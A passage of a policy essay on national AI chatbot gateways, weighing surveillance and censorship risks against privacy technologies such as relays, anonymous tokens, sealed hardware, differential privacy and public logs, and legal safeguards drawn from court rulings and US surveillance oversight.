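Supporters of a gateway can reply that people without one are exposed to surveillance too. Their questions go to American or Chinese companies, which foreign governments can compel or hack. Salt Typhoon spied on Americans through private networks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional inquiry found three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

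This is a strong argument for protecting diplomats, defence engineers and exiles, whom foreign governments have reason to pursue, but a weaker one for protecting most other people. A tenant organising a rent strike in Lyon has little to fear from an intelligence analyst in Virginia, who can't arrest her or stop her housing benefit. French officials have much more power over her life.

Unless the models run on domestic machines, a gateway hides a user's name from the foreign provider but not the user's questions, and it lets the user's own government read them too. The FBI breach also suggests that government custody doesn't make records safe from foreign hackers.

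### Limits of the precedents

None of these systems was an AI gateway, and these cases can't be used to estimate how often a filter or interception system changes purpose. They became known through lawsuits, a whistleblower, and the discovery of faults or intrusions. A filter that keeps doing its original job attracts little attention, so any list of well-known cases will exaggerate the risk. Undiscovered misuse would have the opposite effect.

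Cleanfeed's expansion was partly restrained. For about seven years it blocked only child abuse images. After hearing BT's arguments in open court, a judge then extended it to a site whose predecessor had already lost in court. Fifteen years later, ISPreview describes blocked sites involving piracy and counterfeit goods and mentions no political ones. Russia's registry of banned sites also began as a child protection measure, but the state went on to block news organisations. Britain and Russia both had the technology, so their courts and politics probably explain most of the difference.

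The Dutch university's gateway also stayed within its purpose, but that pilot was short and small. Cleanfeed's record suggests that even several years without expansion are weak evidence that a system will keep to its purpose, because requests to widen it may come only once outsiders know that it works.

To get BT to use Cleanfeed beyond its original purpose, the studios needed a law that parliament had already passed, two lawsuits and a judge who considered the block proportionate. If any of these had been missing, BT might still be using Cleanfeed only for that purpose. McIntyre's 2011 conclusion that function creep was "inevitable" once Cleanfeed had proved that blocking was possible therefore goes too far.

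## Technical designs that limit what the operator can see

Engineers can make a gateway harder to misuse, but the filter and the model both still have to read the prompt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, gives this as the reason the company couldn't use the end-to-end encryption that stops it from reading people's iMessages.

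Cryptographers have methods for computing on text that stays hidden throughout. The strongest, fully homomorphic encryption, is many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Google service. Multi-party computation splits the work among several organisations so that none of them sees the whole prompt. *RealmEye* (2026) reports that one such system runs large models several hundred times slower than ordinary processing. At that rate, a country whose chatbots ordinarily needed 500 processors would need well over 100,000.

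For now, some machine must read every prompt in plain text, but designers can choose who controls that machine, which program it runs and what information the program releases.

### Separating the name from the question

An operator needs to know that a user is entitled to the service, and a filter needs the text of the user's question, but no single organisation has to know both. *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, 2024) sets out an internet standard that divides this knowledge between the gateway and a relay run by another organisation.

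Suppose the tenant from the earlier example asks about withholding rent. Her phone encrypts the question with the gateway's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the gateway can read. The phone sends the question to the relay, which sees her internet address but can't read the text. The relay forwards it from its own address, so the gateway can read the question without learning her address. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted for her phone.

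Other ways of hiding a user's identity achieve little if she has to sign in with her tax account. Anonymous tokens solve this problem. She signs in once to collect tokens and later uses one with each question, and the operator can't connect her questions to the sign-in. The IETF published an internet standard for these tokens, Privacy Pass, in 2024.

Apple's version uses blind signatures. The operator publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*, and the operator chooses the numbers so that raising something to the power *e* and then to the power *d* returns the original. Its signature on a token *m* is *m*^*d*. If the phone sent *m* itself for signing, the operator would recognise it later, so the phone picks a random number *r* and sends *m* × *r*^*e* instead. The operator raises this to the power *d*, which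 gives *m*^*d* × *r*. The phone then divides by *r* to get a valid signature on *m*, which the operator has never seen.

In a small example, *N* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, and the phone chooses *m* = 7 and *r* = 3. The phone computes 7 × 3³ = 189 and sends 24, the remainder after division by 55. The operator signs 24 and returns 29. The phone divides 29 by 3 modulo 55 and gets 28, because 3 × 28 = 84, which leaves 29. Anyone can check the signature by computing 28³ = 21,952, which leaves 7, the token. The operator signed 24 and later receives 7 and 28, but a different *r* would have turned almost any other token into 24. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

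A ministry could use this to give every citizen, say, 50 tokens a day. The allowance would limit each person's bill and preserve equal access, the best argument for a gateway, without letting the operator know who had asked what.

The separation fails if the relay and the operator pool their records. When both are in the same country, one agency may be able to demand records from both. Apple, Google and Meta all use outside companies as relays, but a company that would refuse to share its records with Apple may still hand them over to its own government.

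A state with a national firewall may be able to link a user to a message without the relay's help. Its equipment could record a message leaving the tenant's phone for the relay, and a message of similar size reaching the gateway a moment later. Anderson and colleagues found a timing weakness in Google's relay that could unmask users under particular conditions, though they rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that the traffic of its many users makes such matching difficult. That defence is weaker against a government that can watch both ends. The relay could make matching harder by delaying messages and padding them to a standard length, but answers would be slower.

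An operator could also identify a user by giving her a unique public key, since any question encrypted with that key must be hers. To prevent this, Meta has an outside company distribute the keys for the service that runs AI on WhatsApp messages, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Relays can't hide the identity of someone whose question reveals it, such as a user who mentions that she is the only physics teacher on her island.

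Anonymity also has drawbacks for the operator. The operator can refuse a dangerous prompt but can't ban the person who sent it, or notice that someone has spread the planning of an attack over 30 innocent-looking questions. It can't store users' preferences either, so users would have to keep them on their own devices. In Meta's system, the phone resends the earlier conversation with each new request because the server keeps nothing.

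### Running the filter in sealed hardware

With a relay alone, the operator can still read every question. Sealed hardware can hide the text as well. Processors from AMD, Intel and Nvidia can set aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't look into, at least not with software. Meta first used the technology to summarise unread WhatsApp messages and suggest replies, and has since extended it to private chats with its AI, as PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes.

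The user's phone needs evidence that the machine at the other end is sealed and is running the right program. Remote attestation supplies it. In Meta's system it works as follows:

1. When the sealed area starts up, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The phone asks to connect and includes a random number.
3. Software inside the sealed area creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs a report that covers the fingerprint, the public key and the phone's random number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
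4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip and that an outside log lists the software.
5. Only then does the phone send the prompt, locked so that only this sealed area can open it.

With attestation, a phone checks the fingerprint of the gateway's software before each conversation. If an operator installed a version that copied prompts to the police, the fingerprint would change and the phone would refuse to connect. Students at the Dutch university could have used attestation to check that the gateway wasn't recording their conversations.

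A filter can also run inside the sealed area. In Google's system, a sealed server checks each answer against the company's policies and for copyrighted text before it goes back to the phone. Meta hides the size of the traffic to the models that classify content, because a change in size could reveal the result. A gateway built this way could refuse to help someone make a nerve agent without any official learning of the request.

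How much the operator can see depends on what the program is allowed to send out. If the sealed filter passed each flagged prompt to a reviewer, the operator in the earlier example would still receive about 80,000 harmless prompts a day. Apple has removed remote logins and general-purpose logging from its servers so that only pre-defined measurements can leave them.

Even careful designs let some information out. When Meta's AI needs current information, it sends a web search query out of the sealed area in plain text, through Meta's ordinary servers, to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each limited to 100 characters, doesn't attach the user's identity and lets people switch searching off. But a query that short can still reveal what the user is asking about, as in "can landlord evict tenants who withhold rent together Leeds".

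Meta also keeps its models and system prompts, the standing instructions to a model, private. It records their fingerprints in the log, so outsiders can tell that an instruction has changed but can't read the new version. A company may have commercial reasons for this. On a national gateway, the same design would let a ministry secretly instruct the model to avoid the subject of rent strikes while the system still passed every check.

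Sealed machines still have software flaws. *RealmEye* points out that an intruder who gets in through one can tamper with the model's answers and hide the traces. An operator that can't see inside will probably have more trouble noticing the intruder.

The sealing also doesn't protect questions that the gateway forwards to another company's model, such as Claude or GPT, on ordinary servers, where the provider can read them. To prevent this, the operator would have to run an open-weight model in its own sealed machines or persuade the provider to use sealed ones. The second option now has a precedent. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the company would run some of its models, which draw on Google's Gemini technology, in Google's data centres. Apple controls the software there, and its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple was still phasing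 in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Who holds the machine

Sealed hardware protects users from an operator's employees better than from the operator itself. Anderson and colleagues, ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group, spent 100 working days reviewing Google's system. They concluded that it offers strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google could still expose user data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization".

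The weakness is that, in the audited version, the phone didn't examine the attestation report itself. It relied on a key held by one Google service, which unlocked data only for servers that another Google service had vouched for, so Google could have vouched for a server that copied everything. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Inspection would not remove the problem, because Google also designs the chips that run the models, and Anderson and colleagues consider it unavoidable that a chip's maker could build in a way to extract data.

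On a gateway, this design would make spying much harder for intruders like those who tapped Greek phones, or for an official curious about a neighbour. But a new government that wanted everyone's prompts would have authority over the whole organisation running the gateway, as Google does over its own.

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can also defeat the seal on ordinary cloud hardware. Intel and AMD chips encrypt what they write to memory, but three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, got around this with a small device placed between the processor and memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 and worked on the newest generation of memory. The attack exposed the secret keys that chips use to sign attestation reports. Someone with these keys can make an ordinary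 machine pass for a sealed one, so the user's phone would check the report and then send its prompt to a computer whose operator can read it.

The manufacturers didn't treat this as a fault to repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said no fix was planned because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel took the same view. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attacks to make sealed hardware faster. Cloud companies must therefore keep their buildings secure, and their customers must trust them to do it. *C8s* (2026), which describes a way to manage sealed machines, openly states that its design trusts the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware, even though it doesn't trust the company as the software's administrator.

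Trusting the operator not to open up sealed machines may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from Amazon, because Amazon would lose a great deal of business if customers caught it doing so. It is a poor assumption for a gateway, because the government that the seal is meant to keep out would own the building or could send police into it.

Designers can make physical attacks less useful. Apple assumes that an attacker may open some of its servers. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few of them, and the equipment that selects those few doesn't have the user's identity, so an opened server would receive a small, random share of questions. Apple also photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture and has an outside observer watch the checks on arrival. In Google's data centres, Apple keeps a permanent list of approved hardware and, for the most sensitive parts,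 requires proof from chips made by two independent companies. Meta's log now includes the identities of its authorised machines. With such lists, a key stolen from an unlisted chip would be useless.

These measures protect against burglars and dishonest technicians, but a ministry that drew up the list of approved hardware could add machines it had tampered with. To prevent this, someone outside the government would need to approve the hardware and house the servers, perhaps a university consortium or a data centre in another country. Housing the servers abroad would defeat one purpose of a gateway, which is to keep citizens' data in the country.

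### Publishing only noisy totals

An operator with no access to conversations would still want some statistics, such as how many people use each model or how often each filter rule refuses a prompt. Exact totals can expose individuals. If a ministry learns that one person on an island of 300 asked about alcohol treatment last week, it may be able to identify that person through local gossip.

Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published figure. Let *M* be the program that produces the figure. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

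Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

One person's data can't change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. If each person can add at most one to a count, a standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution that is symmetrical around zero, with an average size of 1/ε.

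Suppose 1,342 people in a city asked this week about withholding rent, and the operator sets ε at 0.5. The noise averages 2 in size and is no larger than 6 in 95% of cases, so the ministry might see 1,339. Suppose also that an official somehow knows what everyone else asked and believes there is a 10% chance that our tenant asked too. He could work out whether the tenant asked by subtracting from the exact total, but the noisy total can raise his estimate to about 15% at most.

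The protection weakens with each release, because the ε values add up. After ten weekly totals at 0.5 each, the combined ε is 5, and the official's 10% could in the worst case rise to 94%. An operator that wanted to publish hundreds of statistics would have to cap the total ε for each person and stop publishing when it reached the cap, and a ministry that wanted more data would be tempted to raise the cap.

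Differential privacy also doesn't protect groups. If well over a thousand tenants in one city are thinking about a rent strike, adding noise of 2 or 3 to the count won't hide that from the ministry. The ministry can't arrest any of them based on that number, but it can send police to the city or set the gateway to discourage the idea.

Some program also has to add the noise, and that program sees the real records. Google runs it inside sealed hardware, with open-source software, and says its staff see only the noisy totals. Phones can instead add the noise themselves, so nobody has to trust the hardware. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it truthfully reports whether its owner asked about rent. On tails it tosses again and reports yes for heads and no for tails. Any individual yes may therefore be the result of the second toss, and the scheme has an ε of about 1.1.

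Adding noise on each phone makes the totals less accurate. With a million phones, the estimated total would typically be off by nearly 900, which makes it useless when the true figure is 1,342. Sealed hardware with the same ε would be off by about one. Phone-side noise would work for counting common subjects across a whole country, and its inaccuracy about small groups might benefit the tenants.

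### A public record of rules and software

Attestation lets a phone check which program is running, but somebody has to know what that program does. The model for solving this is the public logging of web certificates. One careless or dishonest certificate authority can vouch for a false site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Under a later system called Certificate Transparency, authorities enter certificates in public logs, and major browsers reject those that lack proof of an entry. Google can now watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

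These logs are append-only, so nobody can quietly remove or change an entry. The log computes a fingerprint of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains at the top. Altering an old entry would change the top fingerprint, and outsiders could detect this by comparing it with the copies they hold. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints, so a phone can check the proof in an instant.

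A gateway's log could hold the filter program, the classifier's parameters, the written rules, the hidden instructions and the table that assigns questions to models. Citizens' phones would send prompts only to machines running the logged versions. An official who wanted to suppress a subject could no longer do so by privately making an edit that took effect for everyone within a minute. Vodafone's Greek network had no list of authorised taps to check the actual taps against, and a log would give a gateway's auditors a comparable list.

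Existing systems offer partial protection. Apple's phones send data only to servers whose software appears in its public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to examine. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs. Meta sends its fingerprints to the internet company Cloudflare, which signs and dates them. Meta notes that this is a simple list without the tree of fingerprints, so outsiders rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

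A log can mislead people in several ways. A fingerprint without the text behind it shows only that something changed, as with Meta's system prompts. The software itself may also be published late. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to release it, which is sensible for fixing security flaws, but the same delay would let a government suppress a subject for the length of an election campaign. Whoever runs the log could also show most people one history and a chosen few another, unless phones compare the log's top fingerprint with copies held by several independent organisations.

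Governments will object, with some justification, that publishing a classifier lets terrorists test wordings until one passes. They could reasonably withhold the examples of dangerous chemistry while publishing the list of subjects and every political rule. But once officials are allowed to withhold some rules, they will want to withhold others.

Someone must also read the log. Auditors have checked systems built by Apple's rivals, but only for a limited time and scope. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed Meta's summarising service, cautioned that "no such review could ever be exhaustive". A ministry could overwhelm a handful of volunteers checking the log by issuing updates every day.

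### A private filter with new targets

The best-known objection to private filters arose from Apple's August 2021 proposal that iPhones check pictures for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare fingerprints of the pictures with those on a list, and cryptography would hide everything that didn't match. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers (2021) argued that hiding harmless pictures from the operator does not remove the main danger. The cryptography does not determine what is on the list of material the system searches for. Only a policy decision would keep other material that governments dislike off that list, and a software update could extend the scanning from pictures to text. The researchers predicted that courts would order the blocking of intimate images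 shared without consent, and that copyright owners would then seek similar blocking. They considered such scanning a form of bulk interception, even though a machine does the reading.

This had already partly happened to BT's filter for child abuse images, which a judge extended to film piracy. The objection applies with more force to a filter for prompts. Adding a photograph to Apple's list would have caught only that photograph and close copies of it, while a new line in a language model's instructions can catch a whole subject in any wording. Remote attestation does not prevent this kind of expansion, because it would just as reliably confirm that a program for finding strike organisers was running without interference.

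Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) addressed the objection with three kinds of proof for systems like Apple's. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list. The operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it without revealing the rest of the list. And users whose pictures had matched by mistake would eventually be told. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether a list or its operator deserves trust.

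Only some of their methods carry over to prompts. Certification does, since a phone could refuse any rule not signed by, say, a bar association, a press union and a child protection charity. This would make it much harder to add a new political rule where those bodies are independent, but in Russia the state would choose the signatories. Telling users later that they were wrongly flagged would also work, and would be valuable if 99 flags in 100 are wrong. But a filter that judges meaning has no list of banned items, so nobody can prove that a particular item is not on it. Outsiders who send it a thousand questions about strikes learn only how it treats those questions.

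Another reply is that people who use an ordinary gateway already have their prompts read, so a sealed filter would reduce what the operator can see. Abelson and colleagues were comparing the filter with a phone that nobody searches, and by that standard any scanning is a loss of privacy. I expect their objection would apply again if the promise of a sealed filter persuaded a parliament to make the gateway compulsory, since people who now use foreign chatbots or none at all would then have to go through a filter they avoid today.

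The strongest technical reply is to restrict what a filter can do when it finds something. If the sealed program can refuse requests but cannot report them, adding a new target leads to censorship but does not alert the police. Engineers could put the part that controls outgoing data in a small separate program that rarely changes. Reviewers could then ignore the daily rule updates and raise the alarm whenever that program changed. The government could still alter it, but the change would be public.

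### Running a model at home

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer don't need these protections. After downloading it, they can disconnect from the internet and ask it whatever they like. The operator has no relay to collude with, no sealed server to open and no rule to update. Apple, which has an interest in promoting its cloud service, acknowledges that processing on the device has clear advantages, since users control the hardware and researchers can inspect it. An attacker would also have to break into millions of devices one by one instead of a single archive.

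Memory is the main obstacle to running a model on the user's own computer. The model's parameters have to fit in memory, and even with heavy compression each parameter takes about half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which a decent laptop can spare. One with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, more than most home computers have. SK Telecom's model for the Korean service has about 500 billion parameters and would need 250 gigabytes, plus memory for the conversation. The leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models aren't available for download.

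A model run at home also keeps any censorship it learned in training. When American companies ran Qwen without Alibaba's filters, it still left a fifth of the sensitive questions in Simplified Chinese unanswered. A local model also lacks recent information, such as last week's change in housing law, unless it searches the web, which makes the user's activity visible on the network again. And it can't file a benefit claim, so the people with most reason to fear the state's assistant may also be the ones who can't do without it.

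A firewall can block the sites that distribute models, as China's blocks Hugging Face, though people can still share the files on memory sticks. A government could also outlaw unregistered models. It would struggle to find people using them at home, but police could search seized laptops for the models and saved conversations.

A determined attacker can also avoid a compulsory gateway by buying a computer good enough to run a model at home. Most people asking about their rent or their health won't do this, so the gateway would disproportionately inspect ordinary users.

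A tenants' union or a public library could run a larger model for its members, who would share the cost. The machine's administrator could read their prompts unless the members paid for sealed hardware, but they would have chosen the administrator and could vote for another.

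## Warrants, audits and published blocking rules

Officials still decide when police may read a conversation, which subjects the filter blocks and how long logs are kept, whatever data the hardware hides. Legal checks apply to those decisions, and governments have already tried most of these checks on wiretapping or website blocking.

### What the European Court required of mass surveillance

The most detailed legal standard comes from *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state may intercept international communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". Journalists and human rights groups had brought the case over bulk interception by British agencies after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Under the ruling, a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset. Officials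 must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate, and independent reviewers must be able to examine the operation afterwards.

The Court divides bulk interception into four stages. An agency collects and stores messages, searches them, has analysts read some of them, and then keeps or shares the results. The intrusion grows with each stage, but even storing information about someone's private life interferes with it. By that reasoning, a gateway that keeps full conversations interferes with every user's privacy even if nobody reads them.

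The Court also listed eight matters that national law must define clearly. They translate to a gateway fairly easily.

| What the law must define | What this would mean for a gateway |
|---|---|
| The grounds for interception | A closed list of reasons for searching the log, such as named serious crimes. "Public order" could cover a rent strike |
| When the state may intercept someone's communications | Which conversations the operator stores, and when an official may read one |
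| How officials get authorisation | An independent body approves logging and each new use of the log, after learning the purpose and whom it affects |
| How officials select, examine and use material | Who may search the log, and what they may not do with the results, such as deciding benefit claims |
| Precautions when sharing material | Which agencies may receive records, and what a foreign provider may keep |
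| Limits on duration and storage | Deletion dates for logs, preference stores and backup copies |
| Supervision by an independent authority | An inspector who can see a record of every search and rule change, and can stop violations |
| Independent review afterwards | A tribunal that can order the operator to stop and to delete what it holds unlawfully |

The Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects in British law. A minister approved the warrants, the applications left out the categories of search terms, and agencies could search for a particular person, for example by email address, without prior internal approval. Britain also had an independent commissioner and a tribunal for complaints. The Court thought well of both but found that they did not make up for the defects. A gateway with a good ombudsman but no independent approval would have the same problem.

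The defect concerning searches for a particular person matters most for a gateway. In bulk interception, an agency has to find someone's messages among traffic from many strangers. A state login links every entry to a named person, so every search by account is the kind for which the Court wanted a written justification and a separate check beforehand. The Court also thought records of who contacted whom, and when, need the same safeguards as the content, so a log containing only the times of use and the models used would need them too.

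The judgment has limits as a model. The Court gave states wide discretion because bulk interception mainly serves foreign intelligence. A gateway mainly handles questions from a country's own residents, so the safeguards the Court required are better read as a minimum. A government could also argue that a gateway intercepts nothing, since users send their questions to it. The judgment gives little guidance on filtering, because its free-expression part concerned journalists' confidential material. It binds only members of the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022.

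The Court was also slow. It received the first complaint in September 2013 and gave its final judgment in May 2021, by which time Britain had replaced the law (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*). A similar delay would let a gateway's operator run an unlawful system through two or three elections.

### Approval by a minister and a judge

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced what the British government calls a double lock. A minister decides whether to issue an interception warrant, and a senior judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the judge reviews it afterwards, within three working days.

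The judges rarely refuse warrants. They may be deferring to ministers, or officials may be dropping weak requests before they reach a judge, and the number of refusals doesn't show which. A case involving MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, is more informative. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had been keeping intercepted data without the controls on copying and deletion that the law required. Fulford concluded that what MI5 had told the judges was inconsistent with what it had long known. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the rules for years and that the Home Office had not followed up on warning signs.

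Nobody in that case bypassed the double lock, but the judges approved warrants based on wrong information about what would happen to the data afterwards. A judge approving access to a gateway's log would be in the same position unless inspectors could examine the system themselves and report to the judge.

Independent approval also works better when a judge can weigh the evidence against one suspect than when police request the name of everyone who asked a certain question. In 2020, after an arson attack in Denver killed five members of a Senegalese family, police found the suspects through a warrant requiring Google to identify whoever had searched for the address. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but did not settle whether such warrants are lawful. The law that creates a gateway should therefore state whether judges may approve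 requests to identify people by what they asked.

A judge is also poorly placed to approve filter rules. The effect of a new line in a classifier's instructions depends on how many harmless prompts, out of millions, the classifier then wrongly flags, and a court hearing only from the ministry would have no way to measure that. A panel with its own engineers could do better by testing each rule before it took effect.

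### What later review found at the FBI

The United States has an unusually detailed record of reviewing searches after they happen. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. When Americans write to one of those foreigners, their messages enter a database that FBI staff can search by an American's name, phone number or email address. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the programme once a year.

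An opinion the government released in May 2023 showed that FBI staff had broken the search rules about 278,000 times in the years to early 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to meet the standard. The FBI has also admitted improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

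The review found the abuse because the FBI's systems recorded searches and government lawyers checked samples of them. Vodafone's Greek switches would not have allowed such checks. But the court renewed the programme in the same opinion, and the public learned of the searches more than a year after the judge signed it.

Searches then fell steeply. Nextgov reports more than 57,000 FBI searches for Americans' information in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These figures count all searches, both proper and improper. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers. An earlier change to the FBI's software would suit a gateway well. Since 2021, staff have had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, whereas the system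 previously included it automatically.

A requirement to get a warrant before searching for information about an American would have gone further, but the House of Representatives rejected it in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

The court's most recent review shows how secrecy weakens the process. On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme for another year, but Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the intelligence committee, says it also "found major compliance problems". According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department is appealing because the ruling barred it from using certain tools to analyse communications. The ruling is still secret, although *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. EPIC asked for the ruling in October, and the intelligence director's office promised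 to handle the request quickly, then stopped replying. EPIC sued on 24 November. Members of Congress are debating whether to extend the law while the public can't read what the court found wrong.

### An auditor without members

A gateway would need an auditor like the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress created the board after the 9/11 Commission recommended independent oversight of surveillance. Its members can read classified material, and its reports covered Section 702 and the mass collection of phone records, according to Ron Wyden's office (2025). By law it has five members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. It needs three members to conduct business.

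The board had already spent years unable to function because presidents and the Senate left its seats empty. The Federation of American Scientists wrote of one such period, before 2012, that "there is no Board". Vacancies left it without a quorum again in 2017, and members hurried to finish several classified reports before the quorum lapsed, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

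In January 2025 President Trump pressed the board's three Democratic members to resign, then removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already due to leave. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained. According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though staff could continue those it had already approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled their removal illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Appeals judges put the order on hold and later paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire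 members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In November LeBlanc and Felten's case was still before the appeals court, and James urged the judges to treat the board differently (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

The board's staff can still publish reports under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In April 2026, when Section 702 was up for renewal, they issued a report praising the law. They warned that the fall in FBI searches for Americans might mean that agents were missing threats. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". Beth Williams had separately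 urged Congress to renew the law in an op-ed, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

PCLOB also lists a staff report that faults the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats for lacking rigour and clarity, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that the staff now approve of everything. But the report's criticism is largely that the FBI sets priorities badly, and an auditor that criticises only inefficiency is not much use to people who are being watched. In July Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's role in protecting Europeans' data that companies send to the United States.

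An audit body for a gateway could therefore fail without anyone abolishing it. A president or minister could leave seats empty, or keep only the member who agrees with the government, and the body would go on issuing reports under the same name. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an American gateway's auditor would be safer inside Congress or the courts than in the executive branch. The law could also suspend all official access to the log whenever the auditor lacks a quorum. A government that wanted to read conversations would then have a reason to fill the seats, though it could still fill them with allies.

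### Publishing the block list

The strongest argument against publishing a block list is that people can use it to find what it blocks. A public list of child abuse sites, for example, would be a directory for abusers. Similarly, a published gateway filter could help someone find a wording that gets past it.

An Australian leak supports the opposite view. The communications regulator, ACMA, kept a secret list of prohibited web pages and supplied it to makers of filtering software. The government wanted to make every internet provider block those pages. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it described as ACMA's list, with about 2,400 addresses. Roughly half had no obvious connection with child abuse. They included online poker sites, ordinary pornography, Wikipedia entries, and the websites of a tour operator, a boarding kennel and a Queensland dentist.

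ACMA denied that the leaked list was its blacklist, which was less than half as long. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, acknowledged that the two had some addresses in common, and the leaked list may have come from a filtering company that had added entries. The leak therefore can't be used to estimate ACMA's error rate, but it does show how errors can remain on a secret list. Conroy later said that criminals had hacked the dentist's site, so the original entry may have been justified, but it remained after the dentist moved to another web host. Nobody had told him that he was on a list, so he had no reason to ask for a correction. Conroy also admitted that ACMA had wrongly listed a page with a photograph by the artist Bill Henson. The government dropped the compulsory filter in 2012.

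Large sites can get blocking errors fixed without a leak of the blocklist. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles the British list of child abuse pages, listed a Wikipedia article because it showed a 1970s album cover. The block disrupted Wikipedia editing across Britain, and the foundation reversed its decision within days. Most of the worst over-blocking rules in China's firewall improved after researchers published them, which is evidence for making blocking rules public.

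Publishing the blocking rules would matter more for a gateway than for a website filter. The owner of a blocked website loses visitors and may complain, but a blocked question affects only people who asked it separately and don't know about each other. If the rule is secret, nobody has both the motive and the information to challenge it.

A workable law would require the operator to publish every blocking rule unless an independent panel agrees to withhold it. Rules about nerve agents could then stay secret while political ones are public. The operator would also publish the number of secret rules, the legal basis for each and how many prompts each one caught. Someone outside the ministry would recheck every secret rule each year.

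### Auditing with test prompts

Auditors don't have to rely on published rules. They can send prompts through the gateway and see what it does with them. Suppose a rule blocks 1 in every 1,000 prompts, and the auditors choose their test prompts at random from ordinary use. Each test prompt has a probability of 0.999 of getting through, so the probability that all of *n* prompts get through is 0.999^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one block, the auditors need

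0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

To have a 95% chance of detecting a blocking rule that affects one in 1,000 prompts, auditors need to send about 3,000 prompts, which software could do in an afternoon. With only 1,000, they would miss the rule 37% of the time. They can estimate the number needed by dividing 3 by the share of prompts that the rule affects.

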